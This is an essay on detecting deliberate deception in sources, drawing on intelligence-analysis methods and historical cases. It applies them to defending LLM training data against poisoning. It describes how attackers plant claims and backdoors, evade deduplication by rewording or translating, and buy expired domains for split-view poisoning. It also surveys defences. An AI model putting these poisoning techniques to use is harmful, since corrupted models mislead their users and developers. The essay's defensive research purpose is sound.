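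Leaving out F6 pages can exclude genuine scoops, because a scoop is also a 6 on the day it appears. An analyst may have to brief the coastguard commander tomorrow, but a developer can hold a page back until the next model. By then, somebody else may have confirmed the heating pipes or visited the quay and found none. Dolma 3 repeats the pages its classifier scores highest several times, and a developer who doesn't want to wait could at least exclude F6 pages from that kind of repetition.

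### A good record can be built up to be spent

Even an A grade reflects only a source's past reliability, and an opponent can build a good record on purpose. Suppose Northern Harbour News spends three winters copying the ice service's bulletins. Because it is never wrong, analysts raise its grade from F to B. In January of the fourth winter, it falsely reports that Varnholm is free of ice.

Samet describes reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. After 1,000 correct bulletins and one lie, that figure for Northern Harbour News is still 99.9%. The estimate would be a good guide if the site made honest mistakes at random, but a deceiver chooses when to be wrong and will save the lie for the report that matters most. Keeping separate records for different subjects, as Samet suggested, would stop the site from using its reputation for ice reports to spread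 claims about vaccines, but it would not help with this lie, which is about ice.

A record of accuracy is easy to build on the web because anyone can copy true text. A site built honestly can also be sold, along with its good name, to someone who wants to deceive. A grader who looked only at accuracy could give the Hanover Institute a respectable letter grade for its real citations and occasional disagreements with the Israeli government, whatever their purpose.

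Within the Admiralty Code, the best protection is to choose the number without looking at the letter. The claim that Varnholm is open conflicts with the ice service's bulletin and the satellite pictures, so an analyst who graded this way would mark it B5, and the mismatch between letter and number would be a reason to test for deception. An analyst who let the site's good record decide the number would grade it B2, as happened with three-quarters of the graded reports in Baker's exercise.

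## How do analysts recognise deliberate deception?

Grading alone can't protect an analyst from a deceiver, because a deceiver tries to look like a good source. Northern Harbour News's lie about open water failed only because other evidence contradicted it, and it might have worked on a subject that nobody else covered.

A deceiver doesn't always need to lie. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a former CIA analyst's history of American work against deception, includes "true but tailored information" in its definition of deception and counts social media among the channels for it. Every sentence in a tailored report could deserve a credibility grade of 1, and the Hanover Institute's reports come close. So analysts also ask who gains if they believe a report, and whether that party could have arranged for them to see it.

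### Four checklists

Richards Heuer was a CIA operations officer for 24 years. In one of his last assignments he researched and taught the deception practices of opposing services, according to CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. He later wrote a handbook of analytic methods with Randolph Pherson, another former intelligence officer. Analysts who use their approach test for deception with four checklists, which The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits to Pherson. Here they are with the Varnholm report as the example:

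- **Motive, opportunity and means (MOM).** Would an opponent gain from the report, and could it get the report in front of the analyst? The port earns money from winter shipping, and anyone can start a news site.
- **Past opposition practices (POP).** Has this opponent deceived people before, and in a similar way? The port's own website has a bad record on ice.
- **Manipulability of sources (MOSES).** Could the opponent control or mislead the source? Northern Harbour News names no authors, so the port could be running it. The sailing blog has an honest owner but lets strangers comment.
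- **Evaluation of evidence (EVE).** Does the report agree with independent sources, and is anything missing? If Varnholm were open, some ships would have docked there this week.

People are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) describes an experiment in which experts were given an incomplete diagram of the ways a system could fail. They missed gaps they should easily have recognised, and their judgements suffered. He advises analysts to work out what they would expect to see if the opponent had a certain plan, and then ask why they don't see it.

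The checklists on the opponent and the source show only that deception is possible. The port had the same motive, means and bad record when it truthfully announced that its harbour had frozen.

### A letter to a newspaper in Delhi

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed a letter planted by the KGB. The letter, attributed to an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist", claimed that AIDS came from Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme. Little came of it until October 1985, when a Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, repeated the claim and cited *Patriot*, which made a Soviet invention look like Indian news. Newspapers in dozens of countries then repeated it. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged that Soviet intelligence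 had been behind the campaign.

An analyst with the checklists would have had good reason to be suspicious in 1983. The United States was then accusing the Soviet Union of using toxin weapons in Asia, which gave the Soviets a motive to make a similar accusation in return. They had also promoted claims of American germ warfare during the Korean War. And an unsigned letter to a friendly newspaper is among the easiest sources to manipulate.

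The evidence itself was harder to judge, because scientists had only just isolated HIV and nobody knew where it came from. Much later, researchers found the virus in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, before anyone could splice genes. The analyst could therefore suspect the story long before anyone could use that sample to disprove it.

But true stories can also arouse this kind of suspicion. The CIA did give LSD to people without their knowledge, yet a Soviet newspaper report saying so in the 1970s would have done badly on the same three checklists.

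### What makes deception easier

In the late 1970s the CIA's Office of Research and Development lacked its own experts on deception, so it hired consultants. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a study Bruce mentions, set out ten maxims drawn from the experience of deception planners. Several of these maxims apply to planted text.

Deceivers find it easier to reinforce what people already believe than to change their minds. According to Heuer, this is because people fit new information into the picture they already have and explain away the rest. In his most extreme example, British intelligence wanted the Germans to distrust one of its double agents so that the others would look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing he was loyal to them, however blatantly he gave himself away.

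Heuer also cites a study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. The success rate is probably too high, since historians study failed deceptions less often. The second figure fits the AIDS story well, because that story appealed most to people who already distrusted the Pentagon.

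Another maxim is that deception works better when the deceiver controls more of the target's information channels. Heuer adds that people put more trust in a few reports that agree than in a larger number that partly conflict. A deceiver who can't suppress other sources may therefore choose a subject that few sources cover, such as the alleged laboratory in Armenia. Or the deceiver can make one channel look like several, as Soviet intelligence did with *Patriot* and *Literaturnaya Gazeta*.

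Deceivers also need to know whether the target believes their story, so that they can decide whether to add to it, change it or drop it. Intelligence services therefore have a reason to hide what their analysts are searching for. With a chatbot, however, anyone who has planted false text in the training data can check whether it worked by asking the chatbot questions.

### The cost of suspecting everything

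In ten of Whaley's cases, one side got hold of the other's detailed military plans before an attack. Five sets of plans were fakes, and the side that received them believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the recipients dismissed four of them as fakes. They were right once in ten tries, which is worse than tossing a coin. (Whaley was collecting surprises, so he would have missed many cases where the defenders guessed correctly.)

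Heuer thinks deception is a tempting explanation because it makes a messy situation look orderly and can fit almost any evidence. The CIA learned this from the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom some of its officers suspected for a decade of being part of a Soviet "master plot". Bruce writes that the agency's counterintelligence staff under James Angleton went to excess because it had an exaggerated idea of Soviet deception. Afterwards, many senior operations officers did not want to hear any more about deception, even when the White House asked for more work on it in the 1980s.

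Telling analysts to be more alert may not help. Heuer argues that an analyst who distrusts all the evidence has to rely on existing beliefs. If the deceiver is exploiting those beliefs, the analyst will reject the reports that contradict them, even though those reports may be true.

### Testing "planted" against other explanations

Heuer developed a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which makes analysts compare several explanations instead of looking for support for one. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and all the evidence in a table, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help to choose between them, so the analyst sets it aside. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it, checks how far that conclusion depends on any one item,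 and notes what future events would change it.

Suppose it is the fourth winter and Northern Harbour News has just reported that Varnholm is free of ice. The analyst doesn't yet know what led to the report.

| Evidence | The report is true | Honest mistake | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice service says the harbour is frozen | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Satellite pictures show ice | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
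| The site's ice reports were right for three winters | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A photograph captioned "this morning" dates from last August | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The firm that registered the site also works for the port | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Inconsistent items** | **3** | **1** | **0** |

When analysts compare explanations for a suspicious text, the hypothesis that it was planted will nearly always fit the evidence best, because a clever enough deceiver could have arranged almost anything. Heuer warned that once an analyst assumes deception, the idea is "almost immune to disconfirmation". For a fair comparison, the analyst has to decide beforehand what evidence would count against planting.

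The port has no reason to help its rivals, so if it planted the report, the site's pages on other harbours should be normal. The analyst finds that the pages for all eleven harbours show last August's report under today's date. A software fault would explain both this and the photograph. The photograph therefore no longer counts against an honest mistake or a true report, but the other ten pages count against planting. The totals against each explanation are now two for a true report, zero for a mistake and one for planting. An analyst determined to find a plot could still say that the port had faked the fault as cover.

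The last row of the table exposes a different problem. Many people would find the firm's link to the port the most suspicious fact of all, but ACH ignores it because it doesn't contradict anything. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would take it into account:

P(planted | link) = P(link | planted) × P(planted) / P(link)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of false reports on sites like this are planted and the rest are honest mistakes. Suppose also that half of the planted reports, but only 5% of the mistakes, appear on a site with a business link to whoever benefits. Out of 10,000 false reports, 100 would be planted and have a link, and 490 would be mistakes and have one. Finding a link therefore raises the probability that a false report was planted from 2% to about 17% (100 in 590). If the analyst had started from 20%, the same link would have raised it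 to about 71%. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, called the base rate, and ACH has no step for it.

### Does the method help?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training in the method and were told to use it. The rest worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 facts about him, such as his language, and knew how common each was in each tribe and how large the tribes were. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

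Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The training did change how people worked:

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
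| Used the sizes of the tribes (the base rates) | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be checked |

Only five of the trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count only the inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider a better strategy because it wastes less information. Meanwhile, 14 untrained analysts drew an ACH-style table without being told to. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, rather than as Heuer designed it. With 25 people in each group, it could also easily have failed to detect a modest benefit.

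Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, used the same experiment to study the analysts' probabilities. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent, meaning that they broke rules such as the requirement to add up to 100%, and marginally less accurate. Both papers describe the same 50 people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

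Earlier tests were smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one from 2008 with 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes), but only among people with no experience of analysis. Experienced participants had less bias to begin with.

None of this shows whether ACH helps against a liar. In the tribe experiment, the analysts knew that everything the captured man said was accurate because he had taken a fictional truth serum. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence that varied in reliability and credibility, and the probability judgments of those who used ACH were no more coherent than those of the others. But an unreliable source differs from one that chooses when to lie.

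Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. That is a fair objection to the method's scoring. But writing "planted" at the top of a column as a possible explanation could still help an analyst who would never have thought of it, and this doesn't require any scoring.

### How Viginum tied 193 sites together

Viginum exposed the Pravda network by starting with its French site and looking for others built in the same way, rather than by fact-checking the network's articles. Viginum's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes the search.

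The French site had four sister sites, in English, German, Polish and Spanish. All five had the same server address in Russia, the same page code and layout, and the same outgoing links. Somebody registered four of them on the same day in June 2023.

The Pravda sites' design resembled that of some sites aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine. Viginum searched for an unusual piece of text from the code of those sites and found 41 of them. They had the same browser tab icon as the Pravda sites, and their server addresses came from the same block. Viginum then followed the server addresses to another 147 sites, some dating back to 2013, which covered towns and regions in Russia and Ukraine.

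The registration dates also suggested a single owner. On one day in December 2013, somebody registered 25 of the sites at intervals of less than three minutes. In November 2018, 30 more followed within a few minutes of one another.

To find out who that was, Viginum checked archived copies of the older sites. Their footers carried the logo of TigerWeb, the Crimean company, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support", and even older copies listed an email address for its head. Both details had disappeared from the live sites.

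The text also showed that the sites had used machine translation for some of the articles they copied. One article called Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, "the Column". The French site's Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day and night, but never more than nine articles in an hour, which looks much more like an automated limit than an editor's habit.

Together these links make a convincing case, but any one alone would be weak evidence, because unrelated websites often share a server or template and TigerWeb also builds sites for restaurants and sports organisations. Viginum was more cautious about who was paying. It found many technical similarities to Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but said it could not formally confirm a connection.

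Viginum describes much of the content on the 147 older sites as fairly apolitical, covering local sport, festivals and official events, although the sites also published praise for the war and for Russia's security services. Someone who checked a few articles from one site might have found nothing wrong, so it was worth comparing sites as well as reading them.

The network kept growing after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from a European group of fact-checkers and researchers, found that it had expanded significantly within a few weeks. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) put the wider group at several hundred sites by February 2025. A curator who had blocked only Viginum's 193 addresses would have missed the new ones. A program that looked for the same code and copied text might have caught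 them, but it could have stopped working once the owner read Viginum's report and changed the code.

### Which checks could run over a crawl?

| Check | What it examines | Could a program run it over a crawl? |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | An opponent and a subject | No, but a person could do it once for each subject |
| Past practice | An opponent | No, but known habits can guide a search |
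| Manipulability | One site | Partly, for example by detecting comment sections |
| Evaluation of evidence | One text | Not for every page |
| Competing hypotheses | One claim | Not for every page |
| Shared code, layout and links | A network of sites | Yes |
| Copied text | A network of sites | Yes |
| Registration dates, servers and icons | A network of sites | Yes, with some separate lookups |

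The checks on a text take people too long to run on a whole crawl. A language model could fill in the tables much faster, but even at one cent a page, checking the 9.7 billion pages in Dolma 3's deduplicated pool would cost $97 million, thousands of times as much as the first round of filtering. The model would also need evidence from outside the page, such as the satellite pictures of Varnholm.

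Programs already do this kind of comparison between sites during deduplication. A curator would have to do it before text extraction, though, because extraction removes the code and footers that exposed TigerWeb. The program would also find many innocent groups, such as local newspapers with the same owner. Viginum avoided most of this problem by starting from a site it already suspected. A curator without such a starting point would need people to review the groups, but one decision could then cover every page on 193 sites.

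The stranger's comment on the sailing blog would pass all these network checks, because the only connection between the blog and the port is in one sentence, and somebody would have to read it to find the connection.

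## When is agreement between sources evidence?

Checks on a site's code and owners can't expose a single planted comment on a legitimate blog, so an analyst also checks whether anyone else confirms its claims. In the Admiralty Code, a report gets the top credibility grade only if an independent source confirms it. Independence is hard to establish on the web because people can copy a story in seconds.

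### Five reports about heating pipes

Suppose five websites now report that the port of Varnholm is laying heating pipes under its quays. Before reading them, the analyst gave the story a 10% chance of being true. Suppose a site that investigates the story is three times as likely to publish it when it is true as when it is false.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true:

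odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

| Who produced the five reports | Odds | Chance that the pipes exist |
|---|---|---|
| Five reporters, who each visited the quay | 1/9 × 3⁵ = 27 | 96% |
| One reporter, whom the other four sites copied | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| One owner of all five sites, who would have published the story either way | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 | 10% |

The analyst may see the same five pages in all three cases. Only the pages' history differs, and it may not be visible in them.

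Real websites often fall in between. Suppose a site that checks the story publishes it 60% of the time if the pipes exist and 20% if they don't. The first site checks, but each of the other four has an 80% chance of copying the story without checking. Each of the four then has a 92% chance of publishing if the pipes exist and 84% if they don't, a ratio of only about 1.1. Together the five reports raise the chance that the pipes exist to 32%, not much more than the first report would alone.

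Reports can also depend on one another without any copying, as when five reporters misread the same satellite picture and all make the same mistake. A rival port's statement that Varnholm is open all winter, however, could be much stronger evidence than three to one, because the rival loses business by admitting it.

### The Niger uranium documents

Circular reporting happens when one original report comes back through several outlets and is counted as several reports. Intelligence services are prone to it because they often share a conclusion with an ally while hiding its source.

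In October 2001 the CIA circulated a report that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Another report in February 2002 included the supposed verbatim text of the agreement. Both came from one foreign service, widely reported to be Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

One detail matched what American analysts already knew. Separate reporting from 1999 showed that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was planning a visit to Niger, and he did go. The match was good evidence of a visit, but not of a uranium deal.

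The CIA then sent a former American ambassador to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract, but that a businessman had once asked him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. In *Niger Conclusions*, part of a 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the trip made most analysts more inclined to believe the original reports. But analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it supported their own view that Niger was unlikely to sell.

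In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed deal. A State Department analyst quickly became suspicious. One accompanying paper had the same stamp as the uranium papers and described a joint military campaign by countries including Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for most of the 1980s. CIA analysts did not ask for copies at the time because they believed they already had the text. They were more or less right, so the documents and the foreign service's reports were the same evidence.

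By early 2003 the claim appeared to have plenty of support:

| Apparent support | What was behind it |
|---|---|
| A foreign service's reports to the CIA, 2001–02 | The forged documents |
| Papers from the Italian journalist, October 2002 | The forged documents |
| A French official's statement that Iraq had tried to buy uranium, November 2002 | The forged documents |
| The former ambassador's trip, early 2002 | A former prime minister's guess about what a delegation wanted |
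| A US Navy report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin, November 2002 | A tip from a businessman whom nobody contacted; a visiting officer saw what looked like bales of cotton |
| The British government's dossier, September 2002 | Two sources, one of which relied on documents |

In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush attributed the claim to the British government. A CIA official and a White House official had agreed to cite the British because their version was already public, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) explains. Listeners could easily have concluded that two governments had each established the claim. But the previous October, the CIA's deputy director had told the committee that the reports were not very credible and that the British had "stretched a little bit".

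A week after the speech, the US government gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites. The accompanying notes referred to "two streams of reporting", meaning the foreign service's reports and the former ambassador's trip. The notes added that the United States could not confirm the reports. Three weeks later, the CIA used nearly the same wording in a letter to a senator but left out that warning.

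The IAEA announced on 7 March 2003 that the documents were not authentic. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. Checking a calendar would have revealed the error, whereas counting the services that agreed would only have made the claim look stronger.

### What the inquiries disagree about

The American and British inquiries all accept that Iraq's ambassador visited Niger in 1999, and none defends the forged documents. They disagree about whether Iraq was looking for uranium and whether Britain had evidence that did not come from those documents.

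The Intelligence and Security Committee (2003), the British parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence agencies, heard that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had two independent sources. One used documentary evidence that SIS was still trying to authenticate. SIS said the forgeries did not change its opinion of the other source, and it still believed that Iraq had tried to negotiate a purchase. The committee called this reasonable.

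The Iraq Inquiry, a later investigation into Britain's part in the war, quotes the Foreign Office's position that the claim "rested on separate evidence" from the forged documents. Britain had not shared this evidence with the CIA. A minister told Parliament that it came from another government's intelligence service, whose consent Britain needed before passing it on.

Another official British inquiry, in 2004, found the intelligence credible. It also argued that the forgery did not undermine the British assessment, because Britain did not have the documents when it made that assessment. This argument is weak, because the CIA didn't have the documents either when it received its first reports, yet those reports were based on them. The forgery could still undermine the British assessment if Britain's sources had relied on the documents, or on somebody who had read them.

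The American findings point the other way. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons programmes after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a document showing that Iraq had turned down an offer of African uranium. The former head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme said the ambassador had gone to Niger to invite its president to Baghdad. In June 2003 the CIA concluded internally that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. But the Senate committee accepted that the suspicion had been reasonable until the documents arrived in October 2002.

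The Survey Group's findings are probably the better guide to what Iraq did, since its investigators could question Iraqi officials and read Iraqi files. But the findings can't show whether SIS's other source was independent. To use Bayes' theorem here, a reader would need to know whether to give that source a ratio of three or one, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

### How copies turn into agreement

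During training, each copy of a text adjusts a model's weights again in roughly the same direction. The standard procedure does not discount pages copied from other sources, so five copies of the report about the pipes can influence a model much as five independent reports would.

In training experiments, Graf and colleagues shifted their models' brand preferences with only 40 short texts for each pair of brands, repeated many times. An intelligence analyst would count all those repetitions as one source.

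Deduplication helps by removing exact copies and pages with nearly the same wording. Programs that detect near-copies typically compare short runs of words and treat two pages as duplicates if most of the runs match. This doesn't work if somebody has reworded the claim. "Varnholm stays free of ice all winter" and "the port at Varnholm never freezes" mean the same thing but have only one word in common.

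Translation hides copying even better. The German and Polish versions of a Pravda story, for example, may share little except names and numbers, yet a multilingual model could learn the claim from both. Rewriting web pages with a language model can also disguise copies, so developers should look for duplicates before and after this step.

Deduplication did not reduce the number of Graf and colleagues' planted test comments that survived. A program that compares whole pages will not detect the same comment under two different blog posts, because nearly everything else on the pages differs. Dolma 3 cuts long repeated passages, but this may also miss a short comment.

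Retrieval has the same weakness. Alyukov and colleagues collected 34 chatbot answers with Pravda links, and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Ten of the answers referred to "conflicting reports", which made a single network's output look like one side of a genuine dispute.

### Shared mistakes give copiers away

Database researchers studied this problem because they wanted to merge lists from websites that contradicted one another. In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava published a method for estimating which sources depend on which. Teachers use the same idea when they conclude that two students with the same odd mistakes have probably copied. Matching right answers are weaker evidence of copying, since both students may have studied.

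*Data Fusion* (2015) illustrates the method with five sources that list where five researchers work. Three share the same false answers, so a simple vote would accept them. The other two agree with each other only on true answers, which is much less suspicious.

To put numbers on this, suppose two websites list the date on which the ice breaks up in each northern harbour. Let *e* be the share of dates that a site gets wrong when it works alone, *n* the number of plausible wrong dates, and *c* the share of its dates that a copier takes from the other site. The chance that both sites give the same wrong date for a harbour is then:

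- if they are independent, e²/n
- if one copies the other, ce + (1 − c)e²/n

With invented values of *e* = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, these chances are 0.4% and about 16%. The same calculation for the other possible outcomes gives:

| The two sites give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong date | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| The same right date | 64.0% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
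| Different dates | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

If an analyst initially thought there was a 1% chance of copying, two shared mistakes would raise that probability to 94%, while ten shared right answers would raise it only to 6%.

Shared mistakes do not show which site copied the other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests comparing a site's accuracy on the entries it shares with another site to its accuracy on the rest. A site that is right about every harbour on the ice service's list but wrong about most others probably copied from the ice service.

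Recognising shared mistakes requires knowing what is true, and working out what is true requires knowing who copied whom, so the researchers' program estimates both together. It starts with a provisional set of answers, uses them to estimate each source's accuracy and find likely copiers, gives the copiers less weight, and works out the answers again. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

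This method is least dependable in data voids, where curators most need it, because false reports there can outnumber honest ones. If most of the pages about an alleged laboratory in Armenia come from the Pravda network, the program may start by treating the network's story as true. It then treats the sites' agreement as shared *right* answers, which hardly count as evidence of copying, and rates an honest site that disagrees as inaccurate.

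*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the principle of shared mistakes does not work when sites copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. Northern Harbour News, which copied the ice service's bulletins for three winters before publishing false information, would have aroused little suspicion. Sites may also copy from a common source, as the Pravda sites do with Russian state media, or through a chain of other sites. A program that looks only for direct copying can misread both patterns.

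A curator doesn't need to know the exact route a story took, though. The survey also describes a method that looks for hidden groups of sources and combines the evidence group by group. Counting Viginum's 193 sites as one vote would be much closer to the truth than counting them as 193.

### Scoring websites by their facts

Copy detection works on tables, but most web pages are prose. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong and colleagues at Google extracted facts from web pages as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Varnholm, freezes in, January). They then estimated each page's trustworthiness from how many of its facts were probably correct.

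Programs that extract facts from web pages make many errors, which shouldn't count against the website. The team's statistical model therefore jointly estimated whether a fact was true, whether the page stated it, and how accurate the source was. If several extraction programs found the same fact on a page, the page probably stated it.

The team applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. The scores provided information that PageRank, which is based on links, did not. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 ranked in the bottom half for factual accuracy.

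This method is much closer to an analyst's idea of reliability than a classifier that scores writing style. But it partly relies on agreement between websites to decide what is true, so a large enough network of copies could raise its own score. Dong and colleagues recognised that some sites scrape data from others, but thought copy detection needed more work before it could be used on billions of web sources. Comparing every pair among 119 million pages would take about 7 quadrillion comparisons. A curator could make far fewer by comparing only sites that share an unusual claim.

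### Training many models and letting them vote

Another defence works without anyone judging whether a text is true. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divided a training set into many parts, trained one model on each part, and let the models vote on every answer. Each training example goes into only one part, so a poisoned example can affect only one vote.

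This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose 101 models vote on whether Varnholm is frozen in January, and "frozen" wins by 70 votes to 31. If an attacker flips 19 votes, "frozen" still wins by 51 to 50. Because each poisoned document can change at most one model's vote, adding 19 documents cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, they could guarantee that adding 500 poisoned images to the training set would not change the result. For small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the guarantee covered only nine poisoned images. Splitting the training set into more parts can protect against more poisoned images, but it leaves each model with less data to learn from.

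This defense is impractical for large language models. Protecting an answer against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models, all of which would have to agree before the poisoning. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among them would leave each with about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Each model would be less than half the size of the smallest one Graf and colleagues trained, and far too weak for a useful chatbot. Giving every model a full-sized corpus would take 501 times as much text and computing power. Each answer would also require running all 501 models and reconciling their differently worded replies.

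The guarantee is very cautious, however, because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough to install a simple backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents were split evenly among three models, each would get about 83, so a vote among just those three might defeat the attack. This is not guaranteed, because the estimate is based on one kind of backdoor and an attacker could plant more documents.

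How a developer divides the data also matters. Levine and Feizi assigned each example to a part by a fixed calculation on its contents, so exact copies go to the same part and influence only one vote. A developer could instead put all the pages from one site, or from one known network, in the same part. The vote would then resemble a search for corroboration, since a claim could win only if models trained on different publishers' pages produced it. But comments planted on thousands of unrelated blogs would still reach every part.

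### Checking a model's answers

Another defence is to leave the training data alone and check the finished model's answers. Alber and colleagues, who had shown that a small share of medical misinformation could corrupt a model, tested a method that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph. This is a database of concepts and the relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. Their graph had about 22,000 medical concepts and 416,000 relations.

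A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and turns each claim into a triple. It then looks for a matching triple in the graph, allowing for differences in wording. If it finds no match for a claim, it flags the passage as possible misinformation.

The method caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flagged passage in five was harmless. That could be acceptable if the chatbot responds to a flag by showing a warning or asking a clinician to review the answer, but it would be irritating if the chatbot refused to answer.

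Checking a model's answers can catch a false medical claim even if the claim appears only after a secret trigger. Nobody has to know the trigger, because the program checks whatever the model produces.

But somebody has to build the graph and keep it up to date. Medicine has large, well-organised reference works, but nobody maintains a database of relations about Varnholm's quays or laboratories in Armenia. The graph must also be independent of the text that might be poisoned. If a developer built it by extracting facts from the same web crawl, the planted claim could appear in both the answer and the graph, and the check would be another case of circular reporting.

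### True claims that appear only once

A rule that accepts only corroborated claims would remove many true ones. A local newspaper may be the only outlet to report a council vote, and a doctor may be the first to describe a drug's rare side effect. Like a ban on F-graded sites, the rule would do the most damage in smaller languages. It would also widen the data voids that propagandists exploit.

A lack of confirmation is different from contradiction. In the Varnholm example, a single report still raised the chance that the pipes existed from 10% to 25%.

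### Backdoors that make no claim

Checking training text against other sources can't expose a backdoor if the text contains nothing false. The prankster who teaches a model to answer "violet teaspoon" with a recipe for leek soup could use a good recipe that many cookbooks would confirm. Other sources can't corroborate the computer command that Hu and colleagues taught their agents, because it isn't a claim about the world.

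Copy detection might detect an odd phrase repeated across many pages, but only if the attacker kept the wording similar. Checking against a knowledge graph would reveal nothing wrong with the soup. Partition-and-vote could still limit the damage, because its guarantee depends on the number of planted documents, not their content.

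## Can a web crawl's provenance be checked?

A backdoor that makes no claim gives an analyst nothing to compare with other sources, but somebody still had to put it on a web page. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who controlled it and whether it has changed since. For text in a crawl, this means answering three questions:

- Is this the text that somebody first collected?
- Who controlled the page when the text went up?
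- Who wrote this part of the page?

For the claim about Varnholm, the answers are yes, the sailing enthusiast, and a stranger from the port. Only the stranger's identity would make a curator suspicious, and it is the hardest of the three to find out. Developers can check very reliably whether a text has changed, but they have only rough ways to tell who runs a site and almost no way to tell who wrote a particular sentence.

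### Has the text changed since somebody collected it?

Some datasets used to train models on images, such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, consist of hundreds of millions of image links, each with a caption. Distributing the images themselves would be expensive and could break privacy or copyright law, so each user downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years after the dataset's makers did.

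Website names are rented, so if an owner stops paying in the meantime, anyone can take over the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different things. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either dataset.

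Older lists of links are easier to poison. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting its links had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then.

To find out whether anyone still downloads these lists, the team bought six expired domain names from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. It also simulated an attack on its own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

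Language models are much less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl distributes stored copies of pages rather than a list of links. Every developer who downloads a particular release gets the same text, even if the sites have since changed owners.

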